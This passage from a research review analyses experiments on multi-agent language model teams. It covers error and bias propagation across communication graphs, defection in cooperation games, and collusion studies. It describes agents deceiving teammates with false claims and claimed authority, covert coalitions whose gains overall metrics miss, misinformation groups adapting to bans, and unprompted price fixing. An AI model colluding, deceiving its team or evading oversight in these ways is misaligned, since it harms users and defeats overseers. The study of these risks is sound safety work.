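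An error can also have more effect when it starts further away, because the agents that relay it can disguise it. In the ring version of *Corrupting Ties*, the first agent made the final decision after hearing from the fifth. A biased answer from the fifth agent changed about 14 percent of these decisions, but one from the fourth agent changed 28 percent. The first agent may have recognised open sexism when it came directly from the biased agent but missed it after the fifth agent had paraphrased it.

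### Who decides and how often agents speak

Majority voting keeps some individual errors out of the team's final decision. When four of five agents in the mesh gave biased answers in the second round, 10 percent of individual decisions by Qwen3-8B changed, but only 5 percent of the team's final decisions did. In the chain, star and ring, one agent made the final decision, so if the last agent in a chain adopts an error, the team does too.

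The schedule in *Corrupting Ties* also varied with the graph. Agents gave a total of 15 answers in the complete graph and in the mesh, six in the star and in the ring, and five in the chain. Every agent in the two denser graphs made a decision before hearing from anyone, but only one of the five agents in the chain did. A fairer test would use the same number of turns and the same final vote for every graph, and would have each agent give its first answer independently.

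These details help explain the disagreement about chains. In Yu and colleagues' chain, every agent began with its own answer, the attacker could speak to only one of them, and each agent's accuracy counted equally. In *Corrupting Ties*, the chain was the only route to the final decision. Shen and colleagues describe several ways to combine answers, including a majority vote and taking the last agent's output. A chain would look much safer under a majority vote than if the last agent's output were taken.

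An experiment with few rounds can understate the effect of the graph. In Yu and colleagues' factual test, the gap between the best and worst graphs grew from 2.5 percentage points after one exchange of messages to 17.4 points by the tenth round. Most leakage, however, occurred in the first two or three rounds. The attacker needs to receive a private detail only once, whereas an agent that knows the right answer may change it only after several rounds of argument.

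Errors also differ in persistence. The attacker in *NetSafe* kept defending its answer throughout. In *Corrupting Ties*, the experimenters replaced an agent's answer for one round, after which the agent responded normally and could change its mind. In the complete graph, the effect on such agents faded by the next round. Teams with dense graphs may therefore recover well from an isolated mistake but still slowly accept one that an agent keeps repeating.

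### Models and tasks

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of graph. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3 Haiku, final accuracy on facts fell to 29 percent in the chain and 9 percent in the wheel. The chain was still the best graph and the wheel the worst, but nearly all the agents had accepted the attacker's view. In the leakage study, GPT-4o leaked at most about 5 percent of private details. The ranking of graphs was also less stable for the two GPT models, and the tree leaked most with six GPT-4o-mini agents.

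Models can also react to the same planted answer in opposite ways. In the chain and ring, Gemma-4-26B-A4B changed many decisions but tended to move away from the bias, while Qwen3-8B moved toward it. Letting Qwen3-8B reason at length before answering reduced the effect on fairness. In the chain, a single biased answer flipped up to 20 percent of Gemma-4-12B's final decisions but changed the gap between men and women little, so an audit that measures only fairness between groups can miss these flipped decisions.

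A more capable model may resist errors better, but it may also be better at deliberately introducing them. Huang and colleagues rewrote one agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes. Team scores fell by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 with GPT-4o, partly because the faulty GPT-3.5 agent tended to lose track of its instructions and start helping. Both models are now far behind the strongest available, so these figures are a poor guide to how much damage a faulty agent would do in a current team.

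The task determines how easily agents can recognise an error. Yu and colleagues' normal agents rejected crude stereotypes almost every time, whatever the graph. The agents in *Corrupting Ties* had to judge individuals from incomplete evidence, which left more room for bias. Some explicitly rejected gender as a reason but still reversed their decision, for example by treating a woman's education as weak evidence of a high income after earlier accepting it. Huang and colleagues found the largest losses in programming (22.6 points), where a small mistake can break the whole program, and the smallest in translation (4.7 points), where it may spoil only part of the text.

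### Blocking errors can block corrections

Shen and colleagues also ran their experiment in reverse, giving one agent the correct answer to each of 500 questions that the team had answered wrongly. The effect on the final answer was 10.5 percent larger in the complete graph than in the chain. Without the weighting, and again assuming that every agent was equally likely to cause a flip, the complete graph passed on about 2.0 times as many corrections as the chain and about 2.2 times as many errors.

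Extra channels therefore increased both by a similar factor. Whether extra channels help depends on how often an agent has something useful to add and how often it has a mistake to spread. Accuracy on the MMLU questions was highest at intermediate density, which fits Niu and colleagues' theoretical argument that a team needs enough channels to be accurate but few enough to limit the spread of errors.

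In *NetSafe*, the number of attackers affected whether the complete graph or the chain scored higher on mathematics questions. Without an attacker, discussion raised accuracy from 86.9 to 89.4 percent in the complete graph but only from 87.0 to 87.6 percent in the chain. With one attacker among the six agents, final accuracy was still slightly higher in the complete graph, at 85.8 percent against 83.7, although a gap this small may be due to chance. With two attackers, accuracy was much lower in the complete graph, at 73.5 percent against 82.7.

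Channels also let normal agents correct a faulty agent. When the attacker defended stereotypes, its accuracy rose from 4.7 to 22.8 percent over the discussion in the complete graph but never exceeded 10.9 percent in the tree. A star may offer less of this benefit, because a hub that ignores one biased specialist may also ignore one that is right when the other specialists are wrong.

Shen and colleagues suggest giving accurate agents many channels and error-prone agents few. This requires knowing in advance which agents are accurate, which may change from one question to the next. Their software therefore predicts a suitable graph for each question from its text and the agents' roles.

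Builders can also change how agents treat messages without changing the channels between them. Huang and colleagues told agents to challenge the messages they received and added an inspector to review and correct messages. In the two more vulnerable systems they tested, one linear and one flat, the two changes together recovered up to 96.4 percent of the performance lost to the faulty agent.

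## Experiments on defection among language model agents

Defection arises when an agent's own score conflicts with the group's, whereas a planted error can spread even among agents that share the goal of answering correctly. Researchers therefore study defection with games in which they control the payoffs. Most of the evidence on communication graphs comes from the Stag Hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Agents defect for different reasons in the two games.

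### Doubt and temptation

In the Stag Hunt, an agent has no reason to defect if it trusts the others. With 10 points for a successful stag hunt and a safe 3 for a hare, choosing the stag is better on average if the chance that all three others choose it is above 30 percent. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 67 percent likely to choose the stag.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting, even when the other player is certain to cooperate. In one common version, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while its partner earns 0. Defecting gains a player 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against a defector, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

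Messages can more easily reduce agents' doubt about whether others will cooperate than their temptation to defect. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different language models play the Stag Hunt. The cooperation rate was 0 percent without messages and 96.7 percent when each agent could broadcast a single non-binding word before choosing.

They also tested messages in a game where four agents could pay tokens into a common pot and then pay to punish one another. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent got back only 0.4 tokens for each token it contributed. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent but lowered the average payoff from 184 to 128 tokens, because agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Each agent would have kept 200 tokens if nobody had contributed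 or punished over the ten rounds. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 percent, but each contributor then got back the full value of its tokens and no longer gained by withholding them.

### What happens when agents know that messages are hidden

El Mir and colleagues used the same Stag Hunt to test the effect of the communication graph. Each agent ran on a different model (Mixtral, Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek), sent one word and then chose an action. Every condition had 20 trials of five rounds each. Agents saw all the words in the complete graph ("broadcast"), but only their neighbours' words in the ring and the star.

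Each graph had a disclosed version, with a prompt that included an explanation of which words the agent could see, and a silent version without that explanation. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four agents chose the stag, followed by the share of individual choices for the stag.

| Graph | Disclosed: all four | Disclosed: individual | Silent: all four | Silent: individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
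| Broadcast | 70% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 24% | 80% | 88% |

El Mir and colleagues conclude that cooperation collapsed because the agents knew there were players they could not hear and began to wonder about those players' intentions. Losing the messages seems to have mattered little, since the silent ring lost as many messages as the disclosed ring and still reached full cooperation in every round.

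But the two versions also differed in other ways. Besides omitting the number of players, the silent prompt left out unseen players' past actions as well as their words. The disclosed prompt added a leading question about unseen players: "Is it safe to cooperate?"

The broadcast results help separate these effects, because no words were hidden in either version. In an ordinary broadcast game, with no notice about visibility, all four agents chose the stag in 77 percent of rounds. In the disclosed version they did so in 70 percent, so the notice and the question did little harm when agents could see everything. In the silent version, which differed from the ordinary game only in omitting the player count, they did so in 100 percent. Removing the count therefore seems to have raised cooperation by itself, perhaps because the phrase "all 4 players" reminds an agent how many others could let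 it down.

This cannot explain the drop from 70 percent to 5 and 0 percent within the disclosed version, where every prompt gave the number of players. El Mir and colleagues' explanation may therefore still be partly right, but the experiment cannot show whether the notice or the leading question caused the drop. The question may be harmless under broadcast but harmful when some players really are hidden. It would help to test a disclosed ring without the question, and a silent ring that keeps the player count, from which an agent could work out that a message was missing.

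The agents were also too cautious, judging by how players behaved under disclosed broadcast, when everyone could hear everyone. If each of the other three players chose the stag 82 percent of the time, as they did in that condition, an agent choosing the stag would earn an average of 0.82³ × 10, or about 5.5 points, compared with 3 for the hare. The stag became a bad choice only because the other players had read similar warnings and become cautious too.

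The need for unanimity magnified the effect of this caution. In the disclosed ring, Llama still chose the stag 67 percent of the time and Qwen 59 percent, but Mixtral and DeepSeek did so only 7 and 8 percent of the time, so almost every round failed. A task that needed only three of the four agents might have shown a smaller effect. The five rounds of a trial also share a history, which makes the effective sample smaller than the number of rounds. The 5 percent success rate in the ring could come from a single successful trial.

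### One agent that always defects

El Mir and colleagues then added a Byzantine agent that always chose the hare. This made full cooperation impossible, so the useful measure is how often the other agents still chose the stag, which was 50 percent of the time under broadcast. In the first round, 98 percent of them trusted the message. In the second, after seeing the betrayal, 43 percent chose the stag.

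In a disclosed star, the remaining agents chose the stag 28 percent of the time when the hub was honest and 13 percent when it was Byzantine. El Mir and colleagues infer that a restricted graph and a deceptive agent worsen each other's effects, and that a deceptive hub is especially harmful because the outer agents cannot check what it tells them against what anyone else says.

Two comparisons weaken this inference. If the Byzantine agent were placed at random, it would be the hub a quarter of the time, and the average would be 24 percent. The disclosed star had the same rate with no Byzantine agent. The prompt had apparently already lowered cooperation so much that deception could reduce it only slightly further.

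The gap between 28 and 13 percent may also reflect which agents the average includes. When the hub is honest, it is one of the three honest agents being averaged, and it can see everyone's messages. When the hub is Byzantine, all three are outer agents. If outer agents chose the stag 13 percent of the time in both cases, an honest hub that chose it 56 percent of the time would account for the whole gap. That rate is close to the one under broadcast.

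After being betrayed, Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to the hare for the rest of the trial, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying for the stag. The models that persisted earned 0.45 points per round, and those that switched earned 2.42. Whether a model persists can depend on its teammates. GPT-4o switched permanently in all 13 of its trials in one group of four models, but in only 5 of 11 trials in a group of five.

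A Byzantine agent gains nothing by lying in this game, because choosing the hare earns 3 points whatever the others do. An agent that defected at random half the time earned 2.64 points per round, slightly more than its teammates' 2.37 but less than the 3 it would have earned by always choosing the hare. The experiment therefore shows how a team responds to sabotage, but provides little evidence about when an agent would choose to deceive its teammates for its own gain.

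### The prisoner's dilemma on large networks

In the Stag Hunt experiment, every agent's score depended on all the other agents, including those whose messages it could not receive. In a networked prisoner's dilemma, agents play only against their neighbours, so the graph limits both what an agent sees and which agents affect its score.

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) tested this game on 1,229 people. Of these, 625 played on a lattice, a regular grid in which everyone has four neighbours, and 604 played on an uneven network in which people had between 2 and 16. In each round, a player chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and the choice applied to all neighbours. In each pair of neighbours, two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector facing a cooperator earned 10, and anyone facing a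 defector earned nothing.

Cooperation fell from about 60 percent to about 30 percent on both the lattice and the uneven network, along nearly identical curves, although many theorists had predicted that uneven networks would promote cooperation. Over the whole experiment, cooperation averaged 37 percent on the lattice and 41 percent on the uneven network. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues attribute this small gap to a difference in the first rounds.

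Their explanation is that people responded to what their neighbours did and ignored how much their neighbours earned, even though they could see the payoffs. In the earlier theories, players copied their most successful neighbour, which gives well-connected cooperators influence because they collect points from many games. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro (2012) had modelled this kind of behaviour and predicted that the network would make no difference.

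A simplified calculation shows how a graph can drop out. Suppose each player cooperates with probability a + bs, where s is the share of its neighbours that cooperated in the previous round. If everyone cooperates with the same probability x, then the expected value of s is also x, however many neighbours a player has. Cooperation settles where

x = a + bx, or x = a/(1 − b).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, this gives 33 percent on a lattice, a star or a complete graph. If players instead responded to the number of cooperating neighbours, the graph would matter, because better-connected players would react more strongly. The real participants were also less likely to cooperate after defecting, which this rule leaves out.

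Suri and Watts (2011) found a similar result in another experiment on people. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, they placed groups of 24 on five graphs, ranging from separate cliques to a random network, and found that the choice of graph had no significant effect on average contributions to a shared pot.

The graph can affect cooperation. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes later experiments in which fixed networks sustained cooperation, but only when the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating exceeded the average number of neighbours. On the lattice, a player who cooperated with a cooperative neighbour gave up 3 points and the neighbour gained 7, a ratio of 2.3, well below the four neighbours each player had. This comparison is only approximate because the rule assumes a fixed cost and benefit, which this game did not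 have.

Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated the large human experiment with language model agents, using the same networks and payoffs. They called the two choices "green" and "brown" so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. Nine open-weight models cooperated at very different rates on the same lattice. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose a version of Llama 4 for the main comparison because its overall cooperation rate was closest to the human rate.

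Llama 4 cooperated 29 percent of the time on the lattice and 31 percent on the uneven network. These rates resemble the human level partly because of how the researchers selected the model. The small difference between the networks is better evidence, because they selected the model using the lattice alone.

The agents behaved less like people when the software gave them new neighbours every round. Their cooperation fell to 24 percent on the lattice but rose to 36 percent on the uneven network. Among people, changing neighbours reduced cooperation on both, to 29 and 32 percent, although they always played these rounds after the ones with fixed neighbours. Llama 4 also responded to its neighbours' choices differently from people, often more strongly. A graph that has no effect on people could therefore still affect agents in some conditions.

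### Personality at the hubs

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) gave agents more varied personalities by assigning each one a Myers-Briggs type in its prompt. The 16 types are a popular but scientifically doubtful classification. Fifty agents running on a small Llama model played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and chose a move separately for each neighbour.

On an uneven network with randomly assigned personalities, the cooperation rate was 43.8 percent. It rose to 67.5 percent when Qiu gave the five best-connected agents the personality type ESFJ, and fell to 28.0 percent when Qiu gave them ENTJ. Cooperation changed in the same directions in networks of 100 and 300 agents and in two further runs with different random networks, though in one of those two runs the ESFJ agents raised it by less than 6 percentage points.

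This result is less surprising than Qiu's phrase "hub determinism" suggests. The ESFJ prompt told agents to value "harmony and cooperation", so the experiment partly measures the effect of instructing hubs to cooperate. In a network grown by Qiu's method, the five best-connected of 50 agents are probably in around 40 percent of all pairs, so changing them directly affects much of the average. Agents also saw each opponent's personality label, and Qiu found that even agents with no assigned personality adjusted their play to it. Some of the hubs' influence could therefore have come from their labels, before they made any choices.

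The graph had a smaller effect. The table shows the cooperation rate for three random seeds, which determine the exact connections and which agent has which personality.

| Graph of 50 agents | Seed 42 | Seed 100 | Seed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, four neighbours each | 47.8% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Small-world, 10% of channels rewired | 45.6% | 62.7% | 51.0% |
| Small-world, 50% of channels rewired | 36.7% | 58.1% | 47.8% |
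| Uneven, with hubs | 42.0% | 54.5% | 45.5% |

The regular graph had the highest cooperation rate every time, but changing the seed moved that rate by 17 points, more than the largest gap between the best and worst graphs, which was about 11 points. The choice of model mattered even more. On the regular graph, cooperation was 14 percent with Gemma and 6 percent with Qwen, and with Gemma the uneven network had the highest rate.

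Qiu's measurements contradict the paper's argument that regular graphs protect tight clusters of cooperators while long-distance shortcuts let defectors reach them. The regular graph had the most cooperation but the least clustering (the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be neighbours of each other). Its clustering was 0.09, compared with 0.34 in the small-world graph with little rewiring. Inequality in agents' numbers of contacts fits the cooperation ranking better. Rewiring increases this inequality, and the uneven network, which is the most unequal, had the least cooperation in two of the three runs.

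Each prompt in Qiu's experiment included the share of the agent's neighbours that had cooperated in the last round. Removing this figure lowered cooperation from about 45 to about 25 percent, while removing an agent's record of its past games with a particular opponent made almost no difference. Information about the group therefore supported cooperation in this experiment, whereas in the Stag Hunt a notice that some information was missing destroyed it.

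### Copies that defect together

All the agents in Qiu's main experiment ran on one model, but their personality prompts kept them from behaving alike. Without such differences, copies of a model can act almost as one agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, sharply reducing their rewards. The account does not describe the communication graph or give figures to show how often this happens.

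Anthropic attributes such behaviour to how little agents vary when they share a model, a context and surrounding software. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time independently chose the same name for a code branch. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also found less variation among agents than among people. On the lattice, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 7 percentage points for Llama 4 agents and 17 for people.

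Similarity among agents affects the risk that they all defect at once, even if it doesn't change how often each one defects. Suppose each of seven agents defects in 5 percent of rounds. If they decide independently, all seven cooperate in 70 percent of rounds and almost never all defect together. If they always make the same choice, all seven cooperate in 95 percent of rounds and all defect in the other 5 percent. A user who needs the whole team to cooperate would prefer identical agents, and one who needs at least a few agents working in every round would prefer a mixed team.

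Simultaneous defection also looks different from defection that spreads between agents. If agents defect only after seeing a neighbour defect, defection that starts at one end of a seven-agent chain takes six rounds to reach the other end, as in the economic models where agents see only their neighbours. Copies of the same model that reach the same conclusion from the same prompt can all defect in one round on any graph. Cutting communication channels would not stop these copies from defecting, and an overseer might not find any single agent that started it.

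Similarity between models can also encourage cooperation. In Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt, groups of two same-family pairs cooperated 52 percent of the time without any messages, compared with 0 percent for groups of four different models. However, the two kinds of group contained different mixtures of models, so some of the gap may come from model families that tend to choose stag regardless of their partners.

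An agent may have a further reason to cooperate if it knows that the other player is similar. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the other player makes the same choice with probability m, an agent can expect 3m points from cooperating and m + 5(1 − m) from defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected score when m is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a sound reason to cooperate, since neither player's choice causes the other's, but some models behave as if it were. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that agents typically defect in the prisoner's dilemma but begin to cooperate as the similarity score in their prompt rises.

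*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a weaker effect in games where players gain by matching each other's answers. Changing the description of the other player changed the models' beliefs about who it was but had little effect on how well they coordinated. The two results are compatible because players in a matching game already want to make the same choice, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, expecting the other player to be similar can change which choice looks better.

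### When the graph matters most

These experiments suggest that the communication graph matters most when an agent depends on teammates whose messages it cannot receive, and knows this. Suppose the seven agents building the online shop must all adopt a new database format before the launch, and any agent that switches alone loses its work. In a star graph, a specialist receives messages only from the planner, so it could easily find a reason in its prompt to wait for the others. Keeping the graph secret might prevent this, but only until an agent noticed that messages were missing. Posting every agent's commitment on a shared board would address the doubt about whether the others will switch, and would also give an overseer a record of who had promised what.

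If the agents instead compete for a limited computing budget, each gains by taking more than its share, even when it can see what all the others do. The evidence from prisoner's dilemmas gives little reason to expect that rearranging the communication channels would do much to prevent this. The choice of model and the instructions to the best-connected agents had larger effects, so a builder could do more by testing how a candidate planner behaves when it would gain by defecting.

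Similarity between agents matters most when they all face the same temptation at the same time. Using several models would make it less likely that the whole team overdraws the budget at once, but Madmoun and Lahlou's four different models never succeeded at the Stag Hunt without messages. A mixed team therefore needs communication channels more than a team of copies of one model does. No experiment has yet varied the graph, the agents' knowledge of it and their similarity within a single game, so the relative size of the three effects is uncertain.

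## Experiments on collusion and misconduct in language model teams

Collusion is harder to recognise than defection. Two agents that privately agree on who will do which job may be cheating the rest of the team or dividing the work sensibly. One way to tell the difference is to give the team a task with a known best outcome and see who gains when the team falls short of it.

### Measuring who gains

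Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built several tasks of this kind in *COLOSSEUM*. In one, six agents divide a list of jobs among the software engineers they represent. Each agent privately knows its engineer's skills and free hours, which determine the penalty for taking each job. The agents discuss their plans over several rounds, and then each claims one job or none. The team gains points for the number and priority of the jobs claimed, and loses points for the engineers' penalties and for duplicate claims.

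Because the scoring rule is explicit, a program can find the best possible assignment and work out what each agent could have earned by choosing differently. An agent's regret is the most it could have gained by changing its own choice while all the other choices stayed the same. For a suspected coalition,

coalition advantage = average regret of the other agents − average regret of the coalition.

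A positive value means that the coalition's members came closer to their best available choices than the other agents did.

For example, suppose four agents choose from five jobs, and once an agent claims a job, it is worth nothing to the others. The table shows what each job is worth to each agent. A and B are the suspected coalition.

| Agent | Payments | Layout | Testing | Documentation | Security |
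|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (claimed) | 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 8 (claimed) | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 4 (claimed) | 3 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 (claimed) | 8 |

Nobody has claimed the security job. A would not gain by switching to it, but B would gain 1 point, and C and D would each gain 3. The average regret is therefore 0.5 for the coalition of A and B and 3 for the others, which makes the coalition advantage 2.5. The team earns 26 points but could have earned 30 if A had taken layout, B security, C payments and D documentation.

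Coalition advantage is better at detecting a coalition that steers others away from good unclaimed jobs than one that takes the good jobs first. Without the security job, C and D would have had no better job left to switch to, so everyone's regret would be zero, even though A and B hold the jobs that C and D most want.

Nakamura and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.4, read the agents' messages and score the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts, its scores agreed with the consensus of human readers about as well as an individual reader's scores did.

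### A private channel between two ordinary agents

In the main experiment, all the agents shared one public channel, and the experimenters added a private channel between two agents chosen at random. They did not tell these agents to collude or hint that they should. They tested 19 language models with and without the private channel. In another condition, they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

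| Condition | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose judge score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel only | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 2 of 19 (10.5%) |
| Private channel and instruction | 15 of 19 (78.9%) | 15 of 19 (78.9%) |

The paper's abstract concludes that most models have a propensity to collude when given a private channel. But the count of 11 includes every model that showed an increase, however small. If the channel had no effect, each model would have about an even chance of showing an increase, and 11 or more of the 19 would show one about a third of the time. Fifteen or more would show one only about 1 percent of the time, so the result for instructed agents is much stronger.

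The significance tests in the paper's appendix support the same conclusion. Across the 19 models, the private channel raised coalition advantage by an average of 0.31 (95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19), which is compatible with no effect. It raised the judge's score by 0.51 (interval 0.35 to 0.71). The main text describes uninstructed collusion as mostly hidden because it appears in actions and not in messages. The appendix supports nearly the opposite description, since the tests found a reliable change in messages but not in actions.

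Even the change in messages may not be a sign of collusion. On the judge's scale, a score of 2 can mean coordination that "could be normal cooperation", and the average rise was only half a point. In one private message the paper gives as an example, an agent says which job it is claiming and suggests avoiding duplicates. Two of the judge's three questions are also about whether agents tried to influence others on different channels. A team with only one channel can hardly do that, so adding a second channel could raise the score just by making those questions applicable.

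Nakamura and colleagues then tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 task versions instead of 10. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, and the 50 versions appear to include the original 10, so the estimate is probably too high. They describe the result as exploratory.

A private channel also gives two agents more chances to communicate. They can compare their costs and avoid claiming the same job, which would lower their regret even if they didn't intend to harm the team. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment cannot separate this benefit from the effect of secrecy. A useful control would give the same two agents an extra channel that everyone else could read. If their advantage rose just as much, secrecy would not be the cause.

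Agents instructed to collude often failed to carry out their plans, a pattern the paper calls "collusion on paper". Colluding Kimi-K2 agents gained little even when they could choose before everyone else, so competition for the best jobs does not explain their failure. A plain instruction to maximise the coalition's reward increased coalition advantage more than elaborate instructions to deceive and manipulate. An overseer who reads only messages could flag plans that fail, while one who looks only at results could miss agents that are trying to collude and may later succeed.

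### Persuasion and false claims on different graphs

In another experiment, instructed coalitions tried to persuade their teammates to take worse jobs. They presented bad choices as helpful advice, claimed to be in charge, or offered favours in return. The table shows the coalition's regret averaged over three models, where lower regret means more successful collusion. The last column counts how many of the nine combinations of model and tactic had a coalition that did better than the same model's coalition without persuasion.

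| Graph | No persuasion | Misleading advice | Claimed authority | Favours | Combinations that helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 7.3 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 7 of 9 |
| Complete | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.7 | 3 of 9 |
| Random | 3.3 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3 of 9 |

Persuasion helped the coalition in only 13 of the 27 combinations, although Nakamura and colleagues conclude that it generally helps. It helped mainly in the star, where coalitions had done worst without it. On the random graph, claiming authority or trading favours sometimes raised the coalition's regret to more than 2.6 times its original level. Judging from the logs, the colluders seem to have converged on the same job and got in each other's way.

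The difference between graphs may be partly noise. Each condition had only five runs, and regret in individual runs ranged from zero to about 20. If the star graph's high starting value was partly due to chance, almost any new set of runs would have looked like an improvement.

The paper also reports that, in a comparison without persuasion, the complete graph was less susceptible to uninstructed collusion than the other graphs. This may be because any two agents in a complete graph can already write to each other, so a private channel gives them only privacy and extra capacity. In a star, it also gives two outer agents a direct connection that no other outer agents have.

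The experimenters tested false claims with a different task, in which agents schedule meetings. Several adversaries told their teammates that one agent was away all week. As the number of adversaries grew, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion on most of the complete, path (chain), star and random graphs. This pattern suggests that no single message set off a large cascade and that there was no sharp threshold in the number of adversaries. The team's score changed less than its beliefs did, because a mistake about one agent's calendar affects only some of the meetings.

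When each adversary instead lied about a different agent, the team's score fell more but fewer agents believed each claim. Belief often stayed low in the complete graph and the star. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to the short paths in these graphs, which let agents check a claim with others. This is plausible for a complete graph, where anyone can ask the supposedly absent agent directly. In a star, the question and answer must both pass through the hub, so this protection should disappear if the hub is an adversary.

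### Agents that control what others need

An agent's position in the communication graph is only one source of its influence. In the paper's hospital task, most agents ran departments such as surgery or radiology, while one agent, the provisioner, distributed scarce supplies. All of them could communicate through a shared channel, so the provisioner had no special position in the public graph. The experimenters also gave the colluding agents a private channel.

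Coalitions that included the provisioner were much better at getting what they wanted. When they aimed to benefit themselves, their regret was between 0.02 and 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hospital's overall regret was as low as it was with honest agents, so an overseer who checked only overall performance would have noticed nothing wrong. When they aimed to do damage regardless of the harm to themselves, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30.

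Coalitions of only departments had fewer ways to influence the outcome. When they tried to benefit themselves covertly, their own regret was between 0.20 and 0.32. When they tried to do damage, overall regret was between 0.13 and 0.20 with two GPT models and 0.07 with Kimi-K2.

A builder therefore needs to map who controls which resources and permissions, as well as who can write to whom. In the online shop, a documentation specialist and a payments specialist may have the same position in a star graph, but only the payments specialist can move money. In the hospital, differences in control over resources and permissions mattered even though the public communication graph was complete.

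### Groups with and without a leader

Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, asked which kind of organisation makes a malicious group more effective. They simulated a social network of 1,000 users, including a group of 100 instructed to spread misinformation. In a second simulation, malicious buyers and sellers tried to profit from fraud on a shopping site. Most of the agents ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model.

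In the led groups, one agent reviewed the group's progress and told the others what to do, such as promoting a topic that had received little attention. In the leaderless groups, each agent could recognise other members' posts and decide for itself whether to support them. The leaderless groups did more harm in both simulations, measured by honest users' likes, reposts and favourable comments in the misinformation simulation and by the fraudsters' sales and profits in the other. The misinformation result also held with another small model, Llama 3.1-8B.

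Ren and colleagues suggest that agents under a leader behaved too much alike, while leaderless agents tried a wider range of tactics. Similarly, in the experiments on human and simulated groups, early agreement stopped groups from searching for better solutions. A leader might be more useful in a different task. Agents in this simulation acted in only 2 percent of time steps on average, so the leader had about two active members to direct at any moment. Central planning would help more in a fraud that required many agents to act together. A more capable model might also be a better leader.

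The agents in the leaderless group were still connected, because the software gave every malicious agent what was in effect a shared board, with a record of the group's progress and the lessons other members had drawn from their experience. When the experimenters removed the shared lessons, the group did less harm. The comparison is therefore mostly about who makes the decisions, and it provides little evidence that a group with fewer channels is more dangerous.

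When the experimenters kept the total number of malicious interactions the same, a single malicious agent slightly reduced the spread of misinformation, while groups of more than ten increased it. Beyond an intermediate group size, each new member increased the spread by less.

The groups also adapted to countermeasures. When the site put warnings on their posts, the agents worded new posts more carefully. When it banned members, the remaining members began to imitate honest users. The detector that selected users for banning was 91 to 95 percent accurate, but if 90 percent of users are honest, a detector that flags nobody is also 90 percent accurate.

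These experiments did not test whether agents would form such a group on their own, because the prompts gave the members their aim. In economic models of criminal groups, having a leader is risky because catching the central member can expose everyone else. The experiments left out this risk, since the detector judged users one by one and did not use a caught member to find the rest.

### Fixing prices without sending messages

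Agents can also start to collude when their prompts tell them only to pursue their own interests. Anthropic tested this with a pricing game for three to eight agents. Each agent bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. In this type of game, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so each seller has a reason to undercut the others until the price is close to cost.

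When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the experimenters removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

A simple calculation shows why a public board can be enough. Suppose n sellers charge the same high price and share a total profit of M per round, so each earns M/n. A seller that undercuts the others slightly can take nearly all of M for one round. If the others see this and cut their prices to cost from then on, it earns nothing afterwards. With a probability δ that the game continues after each round, undercutting does not pay if

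M/n × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ M, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The limit is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight. The sellers have to see one another's prices, but they don't have to exchange promises. A listings board shows every seller's price to every other seller, so it provides the same information about behaviour as a complete graph.

Matching prices do not prove collusion, however. Perfectly competitive sellers would also charge the same price, but it would be close to 10. Anthropic reports the matching without saying how far above 10 the prices were. Copies of one model might also choose the same price because they reason the same way, without responding to one another. Changing one agent's price and watching whether the others follow would help separate these explanations.

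According to *Institutional AI* (2026), Lin and colleagues (2024) also found that simulated firms run by language models could divide up markets without communicating directly, as long as they remembered earlier rounds. This coordination may weaken in larger groups. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), groups of patient agents raised prices by 36 percent with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Mixing language model agents with a simpler type of learning program prevented lasting coordination, because the simpler programs could not interpret the language models' attempts to signal cooperation through prices.

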